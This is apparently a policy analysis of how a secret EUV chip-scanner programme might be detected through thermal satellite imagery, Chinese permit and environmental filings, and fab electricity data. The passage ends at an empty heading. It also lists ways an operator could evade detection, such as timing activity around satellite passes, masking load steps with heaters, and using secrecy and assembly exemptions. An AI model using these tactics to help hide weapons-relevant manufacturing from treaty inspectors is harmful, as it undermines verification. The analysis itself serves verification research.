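Ground at 20 degrees Celsius gives off about 420 watts of infrared per square metre. If all of the scanner's heat left the building as infrared, the pixel would look about 19 degrees warmer, which would be obvious.

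Most of the heat leaves as warm air, so 117 watts is an upper limit. Chillers blow air over warm pipes, and the air then rises and mixes with the wind. This air gives off very little infrared at the wavelengths these satellites measure. If 5 per cent of the heat left as infrared, the pixel would look only about 1 degree warmer. Two neighbouring roofs can differ by more than that because one is darker or better insulated. Midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square metre, so night images are more useful.

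Evaporative cooling lowers the thermal signal further. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, and the vapour carries heat away without making the surroundings much hotter. Removing all 1.17 megawatts this way would take about 40 cubic metres of water a day. The tower's wet surfaces stay fairly close to air temperature, so they stand out less than a hot chiller would. In cold weather the vapour may condense into a white plume, and then an ordinary photograph could show more than a thermal one.

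Smaller pixels help a lot because the cooler roof around a chiller no longer dilutes its heat. A chiller 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers two or three of HotSat-1's pixels, so an analyst could probably tell whether it was running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises this kind of imaging as a way for investors to check when a data centre starts up.

SatVu is selling a product, though, and its demonstration used an easy target. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centres in the United States, and a site like that draws hundreds of megawatts. SatVu described the image as showing "near-real-time" activity, but the picture may well have been old, because the company's first satellite had failed two years earlier and its second was not yet in commercial service.

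Even a clear image of a warm chiller would not distinguish a suspected site from many ordinary buildings. A four-storey block that averages 30 watts per square metre of floor gives off 120 watts per square metre of ground, slightly more than the scanner in the Landsat example. Hospitals and cold stores run their chillers day and night.

Repeated images might reveal a pattern, but an operator could hide it. A source test stand that runs eight hours a day, 20 days a month, is on for about 22 per cent of the time. A single image taken at a random hour would probably miss it, but ten such images would have a 92 per cent chance of catching it running at least once. Those odds assume random timing, whereas satellites follow public orbits, so an operator can look up the next pass and stop the test for a few minutes, or keep the chillers warm with some other load. A daytime pattern could also come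 from an ordinary office building, which uses more cooling during working hours.

### Dates, sizes and products

Satellite images are most reliable for establishing when construction work happened and how fast it went. The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of the data centre at Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the images showed that the site would not open in the third quarter of 2025, the date Khazna had first promised.

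Satellite images are also good for measuring and counting things outdoors. In April 2025 a plane photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, and a sharp satellite image would have shown them just as well. Hydrogen trailers or chillers at a suspected scanner hall would be equally easy to count.

A building's size can limit how many scanners a secret programme could produce. Judging by ASML's factory, each scanner in progress needs 1,000 to 2,000 square metres, so a single-storey hall of 100 by 100 metres has room for five to ten. That hall could produce three to seven scanners a year if each took 18 months, or 12 to 24 if each took 22 weeks, as at ASML. An analyst could give a treaty body this upper limit without seeing inside the building, although a maker that packed its machines more tightly could exceed it.

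Finding the building is harder. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports and databases, then uses images to locate and study them. Even so, it estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A hall for five scanners a year would draw less than 10 megawatts.

Satellite images are worst at showing what a factory makes. The Xiong'an rumour was wrong about an accelerator, which has a far more distinctive shape than a scanner hall. If an analyst mistakes a 10,000-square-metre battery hall for a scanner hall, the same arithmetic will still give an estimate of its annual scanner output.

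## What do construction, permit and company records give away?

Satellite images rarely show what a hall is for, but its builder usually has to explain its purpose in filings to several public offices. Some of these filings are public, even in China, and they can include the owner's name and exact figures for floor area, gases and cooling water. But small, ordinary buildings require less paperwork, and much of a scanner programme would fit in them.

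### From land sale to completion notice

The table covers a Chinese project from bare land to operation. Cities differ in how much they put online, so the middle column describes only the general practice.

| Record | Public in China? | How a scanner programme could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Land sale | Yes, both the offer and the result | Refit an existing building |
| Planning approval | Mostly | Use a site with an older, general permit |
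| Environmental assessment | Yes, with deletions | Only assemble parts made elsewhere |
| Grid connection | For substations of 100 kilovolts or more | Connect at a lower voltage |
| Radiation licence | Approvals usually are | Use a plasma source |
| Fire and hazardous-gas approval | In part | Store little hydrogen |
| Construction contract | If the law requires a public tender | Claim secrecy |
| Completion notice | Yes, from the builder | Avoid the environmental assessment |

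Planning permits can be very general. Sun Yat-sen University's (2026) draft environmental report for a particle accelerator on its Shenzhen campus cites a land permit with a 2018 number. The permit covers educational use, so anyone who read it in 2018 would have learned nothing about an accelerator.

The environmental assessment contains the most technical detail. A national catalogue determines whether a project needs a full report, a shorter form or neither. Local environment offices post applications and planned approvals online, often for only five working days. The office in Chongming, a district of Shanghai, does so under the Environmental Impact Assessment Law, the Administrative Licensing Law and the rules on government information. In September 2025, the office in Liangjiang, in Chongqing, posted a notice linking to the whole form for a display-film laboratory. Builders who need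 a full report must also inform the public themselves. The Institute of Modern Physics did so for an accelerator project in Huizhou through the internet, a local newspaper and notice boards.

An outsider who misses the five days may still find the form elsewhere. The China Electronics Engineering Design Institute, which denied the Xiong'an rumour, prepares forms for chip projects and has kept some on its website for years.

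Fire and hazardous-gas approvals are less useful for finding a scanner. Chinese rules treat a hydrogen store as a major hazard if it holds 5 tonnes or more, and 5 tonnes would supply a single EUV scanner for 100 days even without recycling. A site with weekly deliveries would stay far below that threshold.

Construction contracts can reveal a foundation or a cleanroom, because many state-funded projects must go to public tender. But the Tendering and Bidding Law lets projects that involve state secrets skip the tender.

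### What a chip plant discloses

In October 2021 the Beijing chipmaker Yandong Microelectronics applied to add a production line to a building it already had. Its application form, *基于成套国产装备的特色工艺12吋集成电路生产线项目* (2021) (Speciality 12-Inch Chip Line Based on Chinese Equipment), describes a 7.5 billion yuan project to process 40,000 wafers a month. The main cleanroom would fill 4,385 square metres of empty space on the third floor. Satellite images could have shown little of this apart from some new exhaust stacks on the roof.

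Yandong left the tables of equipment and materials blank, citing trade secrets, but published how much gas and water the line would use. It expected to need 30 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour. An EUV scanner uses about 24 without recycling, so adding one would have raised the figure by 80 per cent. If the scanner recycled 80 per cent of its hydrogen, the increase would have been only 16 per cent.

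The cooling water is a weaker clue, because several ordinary machines could need as much as an EUV scanner. Yandong planned to add equipment that could circulate 700 cubic metres an hour, enough to remove about 8 megawatts of heat if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. An EUV scanner would need about 110 cubic metres an hour.

The form also shows how completion records can help. Yandong's earlier line on the same site passed its final environmental check in July 2021, when it was discharging 2,339 cubic metres of waste water a day, compared with the roughly 5,650 its permit had allowed for. An outsider could therefore tell that the plant was running, but well below the expected level, which a photograph of the roof would not show.

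Suppliers' filings can also reveal a plant. The title of one form for a gas works in Beijing includes the customer's name, the second phase of a factory belonging to the memory-chip maker CXMT. The works would cost 399 million yuan and cover 6,838 square metres. Guanggang Gas filed for a "50K" nitrogen plant on the same plot in 2024 and for the plant's second stage in 2025. If "50K" means 50,000 cubic metres an hour, the plant would supply about five times as much nitrogen as Yandong's whole line was to use. An outsider could therefore follow CXMT's growth through its gas supplier's filings, even if CXMT deleted everything from its own forms. This would not work for a small scanner hall, because its supplier could deliver hydrogen by lorry without building anything.

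### The exemption for assembly

Scanner makers may have less to file than chipmakers. An environmental form for a deposition-tool factory in Wuxi lists a cost of 1.016 billion yuan, a plot of almost 34,000 square metres and a construction time of 14 months. It also quotes the catalogue's rule for this kind of factory, which exempts plants that only cut, weld or assemble. A plant that only assembles scanner modules made elsewhere might therefore need no environmental filing.

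Testing the finished machines would make this exemption harder to claim, because EUV scanners produce hydrogen exhaust and tin waste. The catalogue also exempts laboratories, but only if their tests create no waste gas, waste water or hazardous waste. Yitang Semiconductor, a chip-tool maker in Beijing, filed a form for a research project that needed no new land and only two months of building work. The project's exhaust contains chlorine, according to the form. The owner of a source test stand probably ought to file as well, but might describe it only as a laser laboratory.

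The workshops that make a scanner's parts may be easier to find in records than the hall where engineers assemble it, because coating and chemical cleaning create waste. Suppose a programme has eight such workshops, and each has a 20 per cent chance of publishing a form that mentions EUV mirrors or high-power lasers. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. This assumes that each workshop decides independently what to publish. A secrecy order covering the whole programme would bring the figure close to zero.

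Local policy can also reduce how much these records reveal. In March 2024, Shanghai's environment bureau changed its environmental procedures to support the chip industry, including equipment makers.

### Grid connections

China's catalogue also exempts substations below 100 kilovolts. A beginner's hall for five scanners a year would draw about 10 megawatts with every machine running. A customer that size can normally connect at 10 or 35 kilovolts, so the hall would not need a substation filing.

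Larger factories do need one, even for a substation on their own site. The battery maker Hithium filed a separate form for a 220-kilovolt substation at its Chongqing plant, listing a footprint of 5,670 square metres and a cost of 140 million yuan.

Sometimes the electricity company announces a connection publicly. In December 2024 it launched a 220-kilovolt substation for Huawei's research centre at Lianqiu Lake, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *New substation to power Huawei's flagship R&D center in Shanghai* (2024). The notice gives the customer, the district and the voltage, and includes an aerial photograph, but it does not describe Huawei's work there. The site is probably the huge complex that, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, Huawei was building in Shanghai to develop chipmaking machines. A substation of that size serves a whole campus, so an outsider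 cannot tell from its voltage whether one of the buildings contains a scanner.

### Why accelerators leave more paper

Accelerators need a licence in addition to the usual permits because they produce radiation. China puts non-medical accelerators of 100 MeV or more in Class I, its strictest class. That class would include every accelerator light source that Tsinghua or KEK has proposed for lithography.

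Sun Yat-sen University's 200 MeV accelerator shows how much the public can learn from such a filing. The university wants to install it in a car park beneath its campus, where no satellite could see it. But the draft report gives the floor plans, the converted area (951 square metres), the planned running time (1,000 hours a year) and the number of electrons per second, which works out to an average current of 50 billionths of an ampere. KEK's lithography accelerator would need 200,000 times as much current, so the university's machine could not supply a chip factory with light.

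The University of Science and Technology of China (2026) gave even more detail in a report on the Hefei Advanced Light Facility, a 2,200 MeV storage ring with a current of 0.35 amperes. The facility has a total floor area of 68,307 square metres, including an 8,520-square-metre building for cooling and other services. The report also gives the thickness of the shielding walls and the size of individual cable openings. The university had to file again partly because it had changed some of these openings, so an accelerator can leave several records before it runs.

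The Hefei report also mentions EUV lithography openly. One of the first 12 beamlines, which carry light from the ring to experiments, is for studying lithography processes. It covers photon energies from 6 to 135 electronvolts, including the 92 electronvolts that EUV scanners use. Researchers can use such a beamline to test light-sensitive coatings without building a scanner.

The beam's energy and current would not be enough to identify an SSMB ring, because a research ring can have similar values. Tsinghua's latest design specifies 600 MeV and 0.5 amperes, and Hefei's older research ring runs at 800 MeV and the same current. An analyst would need a floor plan that showed the long rows of wigglers or the laser cavities, and an applicant could leave those out.

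Even testing parts of an accelerator can require approval, because stray electrons in superconducting cavities can produce radiation. In 2022 Guangdong's environment department allowed a laboratory in Huizhou to test up to 72 of these cavities a year. KEK's design needs 40 to 80 metres of cavities. If each is about a metre long, this laboratory would take around a year to test them. A country building such a machine in secret would have to hide the test rooms as well as the accelerator hall.

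No environmental filing for Tsinghua's SSMB ring appears to be public. Tsinghua does publish such documents for other projects, and in 2023 it consulted the public about the site of a test reactor. The lack of a filing is therefore some evidence that Tsinghua is not openly building the ring, but it does little to rule out a secret one.

A plasma test stand may not need a radiation licence. It has no beam of fast electrons, and each EUV photon carries only 92 electronvolts. International safety standards exempt equipment whose radiation never exceeds 5,000 electronvolts, and nearly all the light from the tin plasma should be below that. Regulators might still require a licence if the laser pulses produced higher-energy X-rays. Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen needed approval in 2020 for a 300-kilovolt X-ray machine, and Guangdong's environment department published the number of its basement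 room. Sun Yat-sen's licence lists electron microscopes by room. Public records could therefore include a microscope but omit a megawatt EUV source in the next building.

### State secrets and deleted pages

The Environmental Impact Assessment Law waives the requirement to consult the public when the state requires secrecy. It also lets the Central Military Commission set the rules for military facilities. If the government classified a scanner programme as secret or military, officials could assess its sites without publishing anything.

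A secret lithography project would probably not appear in the public system at all. In a 2024 form for a semiconductor research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Electronics Engineering Design Institute had to promise that the basic information it put on the national assessment platform contained no state secrets.

A published form with gaps is much less suspicious. In 2026 a maker of car-display covers in Nanjing removed its materials, equipment and production process from the public version of its form. A maker of optical fibre had removed the same details in 2025 and described the removal in the same words. Both gave trade secrets and privacy as their reasons and cited a ministry guide on publishing assessments. Since even a maker of display covers does this, a missing equipment list is almost useless as a sign of secret work.

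Companies that redact their records sometimes leave in the most useful facts. A sensor-chip centre in Nanjing replaced its investment figure and project code with asterisks, but left in its coordinates, the area it rents (14,300 square metres) and the fact that its exhaust contains chlorine.

A large building with no filing might be a better clue, if analysts compare the records with satellite images. Suppose images show 500 new buildings with large chillers. One houses a secret scanner programme and has no public filing, and a fifth of the others have none for innocent reasons. Checking the records would cut the list from 500 to about 101, which is useful but still far too many to inspect. The exemption for assembly plants could make the innocent share higher than a fifth.

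### The Dutch comparison

ASML's expansion in the Netherlands is much easier to follow. The plan for its Eindhoven campus, the permit for its larger hydrogen tank and the decision on its groundwater system are public, and Dutch grid operators publish maps of where the network is full.

The main difference between the Dutch and Chinese documents is that ASML files under its own name and everyone knows what it makes. If an unknown company in Veldhoven had received the same permit, outsiders would have learned only that it had permission for a hydrogen tank. The Chinese documents can be just as technical. Yandong's form gives hourly figures for hydrogen and helium, which is more detail than an outsider needs to spot a change in a factory's equipment. The Dutch permits don't show how many scanners ASML builds, which investors learn from the company itself.

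### Hidden owners and unbuilt plans

Company registers can help in assessing unfamiliar companies, because they list a firm's age, capital and shareholders. Shanghai Aishengna, which reportedly coordinates China's production of DUV scanners, was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan in registered capital (Li 2026, *China's DUV shock*). Few new companies have that much registered capital, so the register entry alone would justify a closer look.

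Shareholders are harder to interpret. According to the report on SemiWiki, one Shenzhen state investor backs SiCarrier, SwaySure and Pengxinwei, another chipmaker with links to Huawei, but a city investment fund may well own parts of many unrelated firms. In May 2025 DIGITIMES wrote that Huawei was believed to operate at least 11 chip plants across China. If other companies nominally run the plants, as Wccftech's *Huawei Is Reportedly Building a Mega Chip Facility in China* predicted for the new ones in Shenzhen, searching the permits for Huawei's name would miss them.

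Renting space can also obscure a tenant's work, even when the tenant isn't trying to hide it. A photonics laboratory in Nanjing filed a form for 2,180 square metres in a building owned by an automation company. The landlord's land and planning records would not mention photonics.

Even honest filings contain mistakes. The Hefei report gives two dates for one of its own approvals, February 2026 in the preface and January a few pages later, with a different reference number each time. Chongming's environment office warns that it posts applicants' documents as received and that readers rely on them at their own risk.

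Filings can also come too late to give early warning. An optics maker in Wuxi admitted on its form to starting construction before it had approval. The project code suggests that it registered the work in April 2023, but the official approval has a 2026 reference number. An outsider relying on new filings could have learned of the project almost three years late.

Other projects have complete paperwork but never produce anything. The standard Chinese form has a box for projects that need a new review because their approval is more than five years old. The chipmaker HSMC announced a 128 billion yuan plant in Wuhan, then collapsed around 2020 without starting production. Satellite images are a good check against mistaking paperwork for production.

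## Can electricity data reveal a scanner inside a working fab?

An EUV scanner uses more electricity than any other machine in a fab, but the whole fab uses about a hundred times as much. Someone who knew only the site's total would probably miss one new scanner. Even if they noticed the increase, they could not tell whether it came from a scanner or a new chiller. The fab's owner and its electricity company hold more detailed data.

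### One scanner in a 104-megawatt fab

TechInsights' projection of 54,000 gigawatt-hours for 2030 covers 59 leading-edge fabs: 31 that already had EUV and 28 that the firm expected by then, as Flaherty reports. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools* divides the total by 59 and gets 915 gigawatt-hours each, which is an average load of 104 megawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year. A scanner that draws 1.17 megawatts would make up about 1.1 per cent of that load.

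Using TechInsights' figure of 11 per cent, EUV tools would draw 11.5 megawatts of this load, equivalent to roughly ten scanners in the average EUV fab, and a secret scanner would add one more. A Chinese fab full of DUV machines would have no other EUV scanners, but a secret one would still account for much the same share of the total load.

The 104 megawatts is an average taken from a projection, so it needs checking. The industry association SEMI also puts the load of a large fab at about 100 megawatts. SMIC and TSMC publish company-wide totals, which allow a rougher check. SMIC's *2025 环境、社会及管治 (ESG) 报告* (2026) (Environmental, Social and Governance Report) puts the company's electricity use in 2025 at 4,971 gigawatt-hours, an average of 567 megawatts. SMIC has at least six sites, since six hold green-factory certificates, so the average per site is at most 95 megawatts. SMIC's fabs are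 also obvious places to install a home-built scanner.

The 104-megawatt average is probably too low for TSMC's biggest sites. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company used 30,990 gigawatt-hours of energy in 2025, and 92.8 per cent of it was purchased electricity. That electricity averages 3.3 gigawatts, more than half of what TechInsights projects for all the world's EUV fabs in 2030, although some of it goes to older fabs without EUV. At a 300-megawatt site, one scanner would be 0.4 per cent of the load.

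### What makes a fab's load change

Sources disagree about how much of a fab's electricity goes to the machines that process wafers. *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*, by the think tank interface, puts the share at around 56 per cent, while TrendForce quotes 46.1 per cent for TSMC. They may differ in which equipment they count as part of the building. The think tank includes vacuum systems and gas abatement (the cleaning of exhaust gases) in that category. These two use 20 per cent of a fab's power, according to *Fab mitigates carbon footprint with new energy efficiency initiatives*, an article by the pump maker Edwards, so counting them with the machines instead would greatly increase the machines' share.

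The *Worldwide Fab Energy Survey Report* (1999) by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has the most detailed breakdown of fab electricity use, but it is old. It covers 14 fabs in the United States, Europe and Asia. The table applies the survey's percentages to a 104-megawatt fab.

| Part of the fab | Share | Load (MW) | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tools | just over 40% | 42 | Production, new machines |
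| Chillers | about 25% | 26 | Weather, heat from the tools |
| Recirculating air units | about 11% | 11 | Very little |
| Fresh air, exhaust, pumps, gases, pure water and the rest | about 24% | 25 | Weather, production |

Weather matters less than one might expect, because most of the air in a cleanroom goes round and round inside the building. One fab in EPRI's survey recorded the cooling for this air every hour for a year. On the trend line through its data, a rise of 10 degrees Celsius outdoors increases the cooling by only about 3 per cent. (The text gives a sensitivity of 2 per cent per degree Fahrenheit, but the graph implies about 0.2.)

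The fab has to replace the air that its exhaust fans remove, and the electricity it uses to cool and dry the incoming air depends on the weather. EPRI estimates that a site with an average temperature of 21 degrees Celsius needs about seven times as much cooling for fresh air as one at 7 degrees. If a hot, humid week raises the chillers' electricity use by 5 per cent, the load of a 104-megawatt fab goes up by 1.3 megawatts, slightly more than a scanner would add.

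An analyst can correct for the weather using public records. Correcting for production is harder because chipmakers rarely publish weekly output for a single fab. *Analysis of Energy Consumption in Fabs* (Pillai, 2011) combined three industry surveys from 1997 to 2011 and found that energy per unit of output fell by around 26 per cent for each doubling of production. A fab with twice the output therefore uses about 47 per cent more energy. By the same formula, a 2 per cent rise in output adds about as much load as one scanner. This is only a rough guide, because the paper compared different fabs over 14 years and newer technology explains part of the effect. Within a single fab, weekly changes in output probably affect energy use less, because many machines use a lot of power even while they wait for wafers.

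Fabs also become more efficient as their engineers gain experience. TSMC got 50 per cent more output per kilowatt-hour from its 3-nanometre process in the second year of volume production than in the first. In 2025 it also carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures, which save about 900 gigawatt-hours a year. That averages 103 megawatts, as much as a whole fab uses in TechInsights' projection. About half of the saving comes from new machines that use less energy than they otherwise would have, so TSMC's load did not fall by the full amount.

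Some energy-saving measures cut a fab's power use by much more than a scanner draws. TSMC's fabs keep backup scrubbers hot in case the main units that treat exhaust gas fail. A new sleep mode for 2,444 of the backups saves 85 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 9.7 megawatts, or the load of eight scanners. In Arizona, more efficient machines and better settings save an average of 3.3 megawatts at a single site. The same site has solar panels over its car park with a peak output of 14.6 megawatts. On a day of broken cloud, its grid draw could vary by several megawatts even if the fab's own power use stayed constant.

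### Testing for a step

Suppose an analyst has the average load for each day and suspects that a scanner started up on a particular date. The simplest test compares the average before that date with the average after it:

score = ΔP / (σ√(2/n))

Here ΔP is the change in load, σ (sigma) is the typical day-to-day variation, and n is the number of effectively independent days on each side. The denominator is the typical difference due to chance, so random variation often produces a score of 1 but rarely a score of 3.

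For a 1.17-megawatt scanner and an assumed σ of 2 megawatts, 30 days of data on each side give a score of about 2.3, and five days give about 0.9. The table shows how much the score changes with σ. All the scores are illustrative.

| σ (MW) | Score with n = 5 | Score with n = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A month of data may contain much less information than 30 independent days would. Hot weather and busy production schedules last for several days, so today's load partly repeats yesterday's. If the correlation between one day and the next is r, then n calendar days count for roughly n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, 30 days count for about five, and the score drops from 2.3 to 0.9.

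The score also varies by chance, so an expected score of 2.3 does not guarantee a detection. If the analyst raises an alarm at any score above 2, the test detects the scanner about 61 per cent of the time with 30 independent days of data and 14 per cent of the time with five. It gives a false alarm in 2.3 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed. Checking 59 fabs once a month would involve 708 comparisons a year and produce about 16 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3 would cut these to about one a year, but the test would then detect the scanner only 23 per cent of the time, even with 30 independent days.

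A measured σ from a real fab would be much more useful than an assumed one, but the EPRI survey gives only peak and average loads. In ten of the surveyed fabs, the average load was between 6 and 50 per cent below the peak. This gap shows that fab loads vary, but it can't be used as σ because a peak may come from a single hot afternoon or an unusual test.

Data centres offer a loose comparison, as they also run day and night. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the load of an AI data centre over 185 days. The difference between each day's highest and lowest hourly load averaged 3.42 megawatts, or about 6 per cent of the load. That is nearly the power draw of three scanners, so comparing single readings from different hours would be useless. Daily averages remove most of this swing, so 3.42 megawatts cannot be used as σ.

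The data centre's growth is a more serious problem for the test. Its average load rose in steps from 46 megawatts in the first week to 64 in the last, as the operator added capacity. At that pace, a 30-day average would be about 3 megawatts higher than the previous one even without a scanner.

Chinese fabs are growing too. SMIC's average load rose by about 105 megawatts between 2024 and 2025. If six sites shared this growth equally, each site's load grew by the equivalent of one scanner every three and a half weeks. The analyst could fit a trend line and look for a step on top of it, but a step and a steady rise look quite similar over two months. Estimating both from the same data doubles the uncertainty about the step, which reduces the score from 2.3 to 1.1.

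### Which machine caused the step?

Even if the fab is not growing, σ is small, and the load clearly rises by 1.2 megawatts one day and stays there, many things other than a scanner could be the cause. A large chiller can draw about a megawatt. About 300 of TSMC's backup scrubbers leaving sleep mode would have the same effect, and so would a few new furnaces and etching machines.

A fab's declared scanners could also raise its average load. TSMC's EUV machines now each cut their power use by around half a megawatt when idle and raise it again later. If two of them spent less time idle after a new order arrived, the average load would rise by less than a megawatt. TSMC plans to use this power-saving system on all its EUV machines by the end of 2026 and is looking at similar functions for DUV machines, so fab loads will probably become more irregular.

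A real scanner might not cause a 1.2-megawatt step either. In a fab that now exposes each critical layer four times on DUV machines, one EUV scanner at 230 wafers an hour could take over the work of about three immersion scanners. Each of these draws 0.17 megawatts, so switching off all three would save 0.5 megawatts. The net step would then be less than 0.7 megawatts, and its score would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. The fab would also use less electricity for etching and coating, which would make the step even smaller.

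On the other hand, a scanner brought in to expand production would need many other machines around it. With EUV at 11 per cent of the load, each scanner goes with about 9.5 megawatts of other equipment. The combined increase of nearly 11 megawatts would be easy to see, but it would look like any other expansion of the fab.

The analyst can't estimate the fab's expected electricity use precisely enough to attribute any excess to hidden machines. Pillai found that the least efficient fab used more than five times as much energy per unit of output as the most efficient one, which is far too much variation to detect a difference of 1 per cent. Adding up the rated power of all the declared machines would not work either, because EPRI found that tools use "dramatically less" than their manufacturers' ratings. A 10 per cent error in a tool load of 42 megawatts would be enough to hide three scanners.

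An operator who expects this kind of monitoring could also hide the step in electricity use. The fab could run electric heaters for two months before the scanner starts, then turn them down as the scanner's load increases. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1.17 megawatts of heaters for 60 days would cost about $170,000. The operator could instead start the scanner during an energy-saving programme, at no extra cost.

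### Who holds which data

The more detailed the data, the fewer people can see them. The table shows how large one scanner would be in each kind.

| Data | Who has access | One scanner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual company reports | Everyone | 0.04% at TSMC, 0.2% at SMIC |
| Regional or industry statistics | Often everyone | 0.02% of Taiwan's chip industry |
| Substation capacity | Often everyone | Does not show actual use |
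| Readings every 15 minutes for one site | Electricity company and fab | About 1% |
| Sub-metering of a bay or machine | Fab | From several per cent to nearly all |
| Electrical waveform | Whoever can put a sensor on the site's supply | Depends on where the sensor is |

Annual reports cover too many sites and too much time to reveal a single scanner. SMIC's electricity use rose by 906 gigawatt-hours in 2025, about 90 times what a scanner would use in a year at full power. Its reported electricity use per unit of output fell by 8 per cent that year. Together these figures imply that output rose by about a third, which easily accounts for the extra electricity. The environmental data come mainly from SMIC's internal statistics, and only the financial figures in the report come from audited accounts.

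Statistics for a region or an industry are even less useful for detecting a scanner. TrendForce reports that Taiwan's electricity company, Taipower, expects the chip industry to use about 52 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 and 110 billion in 2035. The industry's load would grow by an average of 2 megawatts a day, equivalent to adding a new scanner about every 14 hours. Taipower also expects chips and AI together to add more than 5 gigawatts of demand by 2030.

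Substation capacity is easier to find out, but it shows only the most that a site can draw. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the chip designer MediaTek has opened a data centre in Taiwan with a maximum capacity of 45 megawatts, of which the first phase provides only 15. Someone who knew only the maximum would overestimate the first phase threefold. The unused 30 megawatts could supply 25 scanners without any change to the grid connection.

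Interval data, which record the load about every 15 minutes, are the most detailed data that an electricity company normally has. They exist for at least some fabs, because TSMC takes part in a Taiwanese pilot programme that matches renewable power to each fab's demand in 15-minute intervals. Such data would help an analyst distinguish a sudden jump from a slow seasonal change. But chillers also start suddenly, and a careful operator could raise the scanner's load gradually. Each reading would also average over more than 50 wafers, so the data would not show how the scanner's load changes as it processes each wafer.

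A foreign analyst would have difficulty getting these data, because China's main grid companies belong to the state, which would presumably also be running the scanner programme. An electricity company's meter also doesn't record any power that the fab generates itself. TSMC generated over 25 gigawatt-hours in 2025, mostly from solar panels, enough to run about two and a half scanners for a year.

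Sub-metering would make a scanner much easier to find. If 20 immersion scanners share one supply cable and draw 0.17 megawatts each, adding an EUV scanner to that cable would raise the load by about a third. Some fabs that EPRI surveyed ran a cable to each group of machines, and others ran separate cables to single machines.

But few of these fabs had extensive metering. EPRI asked them to measure the cooling that each system received and compare it with the output of the central plant. In the median case, the separate measurements accounted for only 62 per cent of the total. The survey is from 1999, and modern fabs probably have better meters, but a gap of that size could hide many scanners. The operator also decides how to wire the building and could power a secret scanner from the chillers' cable, so voluntary sub-metering would prove little unless a treaty let inspectors check the wiring.

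### Recognising a machine by its waveform

There may be a way around the shortage of meters, because different machines distort the current in different ways and some have a recognisable pattern when they start and stop. Researchers have used these differences to identify household appliances from a single sensor where the electricity enters the house, a method called non-intrusive load monitoring. For example, a kettle causes a clean step in the current and a fridge motor causes a short surge, and software can learn to tell them apart.

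An EUV scanner uses electricity in some unusual ways. Its drive laser needs a lot of radio-frequency power and fires 50,000 times a second. At 230 wafers an hour, the scanner starts a new wafer about every 16 seconds. If the laser shut down between wafers, the load could rise and fall by about 400 kilowatts at that interval, which few other machines would do.

These patterns may not reach the site's main supply. The laser's power supplies store energy between pulses, and transformers further weaken fast fluctuations. If the operator leaves the laser on between wafers, there is no 16-second rhythm. The fab also has hundreds of other machines with radio-frequency supplies and motors running at once, so picking out one machine is far harder than in a house.

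The software also needs example waveforms from the kind of machine it is meant to detect. Engineers could record an ASML scanner in a friendly country, but a domestically built machine might use a solid-state laser or a different power supply and produce quite a different waveform. The method would be more useful for checking that a known scanner had stopped running, since inspectors could record that machine beforehand.

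### A laboratory with its own meter

A full-power source test stand in its own building is much easier to detect. A laboratory building the size of ASML's in San Jose would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts, so a 1.1-megawatt stand would nearly triple its load. If the building's daily average normally varied by 0.05 megawatts, comparing just one day before the stand started with one day after would give a score of about 16. If the stand ran continuously, the electricity company would notice the change on the next bill.

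But a megawatt is an ordinary amount of electricity for a business. By SEMI's comparison of 100 megawatts to 50,000 homes, a scanner uses as much electricity as about 600 homes, far less than the "small city" in Tom's Hardware's article. TSMC requires suppliers whose factories each use more than 5 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of only 0.57 megawatts, to report their greenhouse gas emissions and have an outside body check the figures. A full-power stand that ran for more than about half the year would cross that threshold, but so would plenty of factories that make chemicals or machine parts.

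An electricity company could use its own records to narrow the search for a test stand. Suppose a province has 5,000 customers that draw between 0.5 and 3 megawatts, and one of them is a test stand. If 4 per cent of these customers doubled their load within the past year, 200 are left. If only 2 per cent of those have registered as laboratories or optics companies, four are left, and somebody could visit them all. But the programme could register the building as a plastics workshop, and it would then be among the other 196.

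### Ten scanners, or fifty

The test for a step works far better with more scanners. The table again assumes a σ of 2 megawatts and a fab that drew 104 megawatts before the scanners arrived.

| Scanners added | Extra load (MW) | Increase | Score with n = 5 | Score with n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.1% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 11% | 9.2 | 23 |
| 50 | 58.5 | 56% | 46 | 113 |

Ten scanners would be obvious in daily data only if they all started at once, which they would not. If a domestic maker delivered ten over a year, they would add about 1 megawatt a month, and a SMIC site whose demand grows by 17 megawatts a year already adds more than that. The electricity company would see the total growth without knowing how much of it came from scanners. The evidence would be stronger at a fab that claimed to have installed nothing new, because an unexplained increase of 12 megawatts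 would be a good reason to ask for an inspection.

The owner would have difficulty hiding the electricity use of fifty scanners. According to TechInsights, clusters of EUV scanners and their support systems can draw tens of megawatts, enough that chipmakers have to plan for new substations. The extra load would also require a lot more cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The fab's total power use would rise by a factor of about 1.6, slightly more than the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates of power use from cooling equipment.

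Fifty scanners would also use about 510 gigawatt-hours a year, a tenth of SMIC's total in 2025 and enough to matter even in an annual report. But SMIC's consumption grew by nearly twice the scanners' use in a single year while it was openly expanding. A country could also spread the fifty scanners over ten fabs, which would add only about 6 megawatts at each site.

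## How have secret programmes come to light before?

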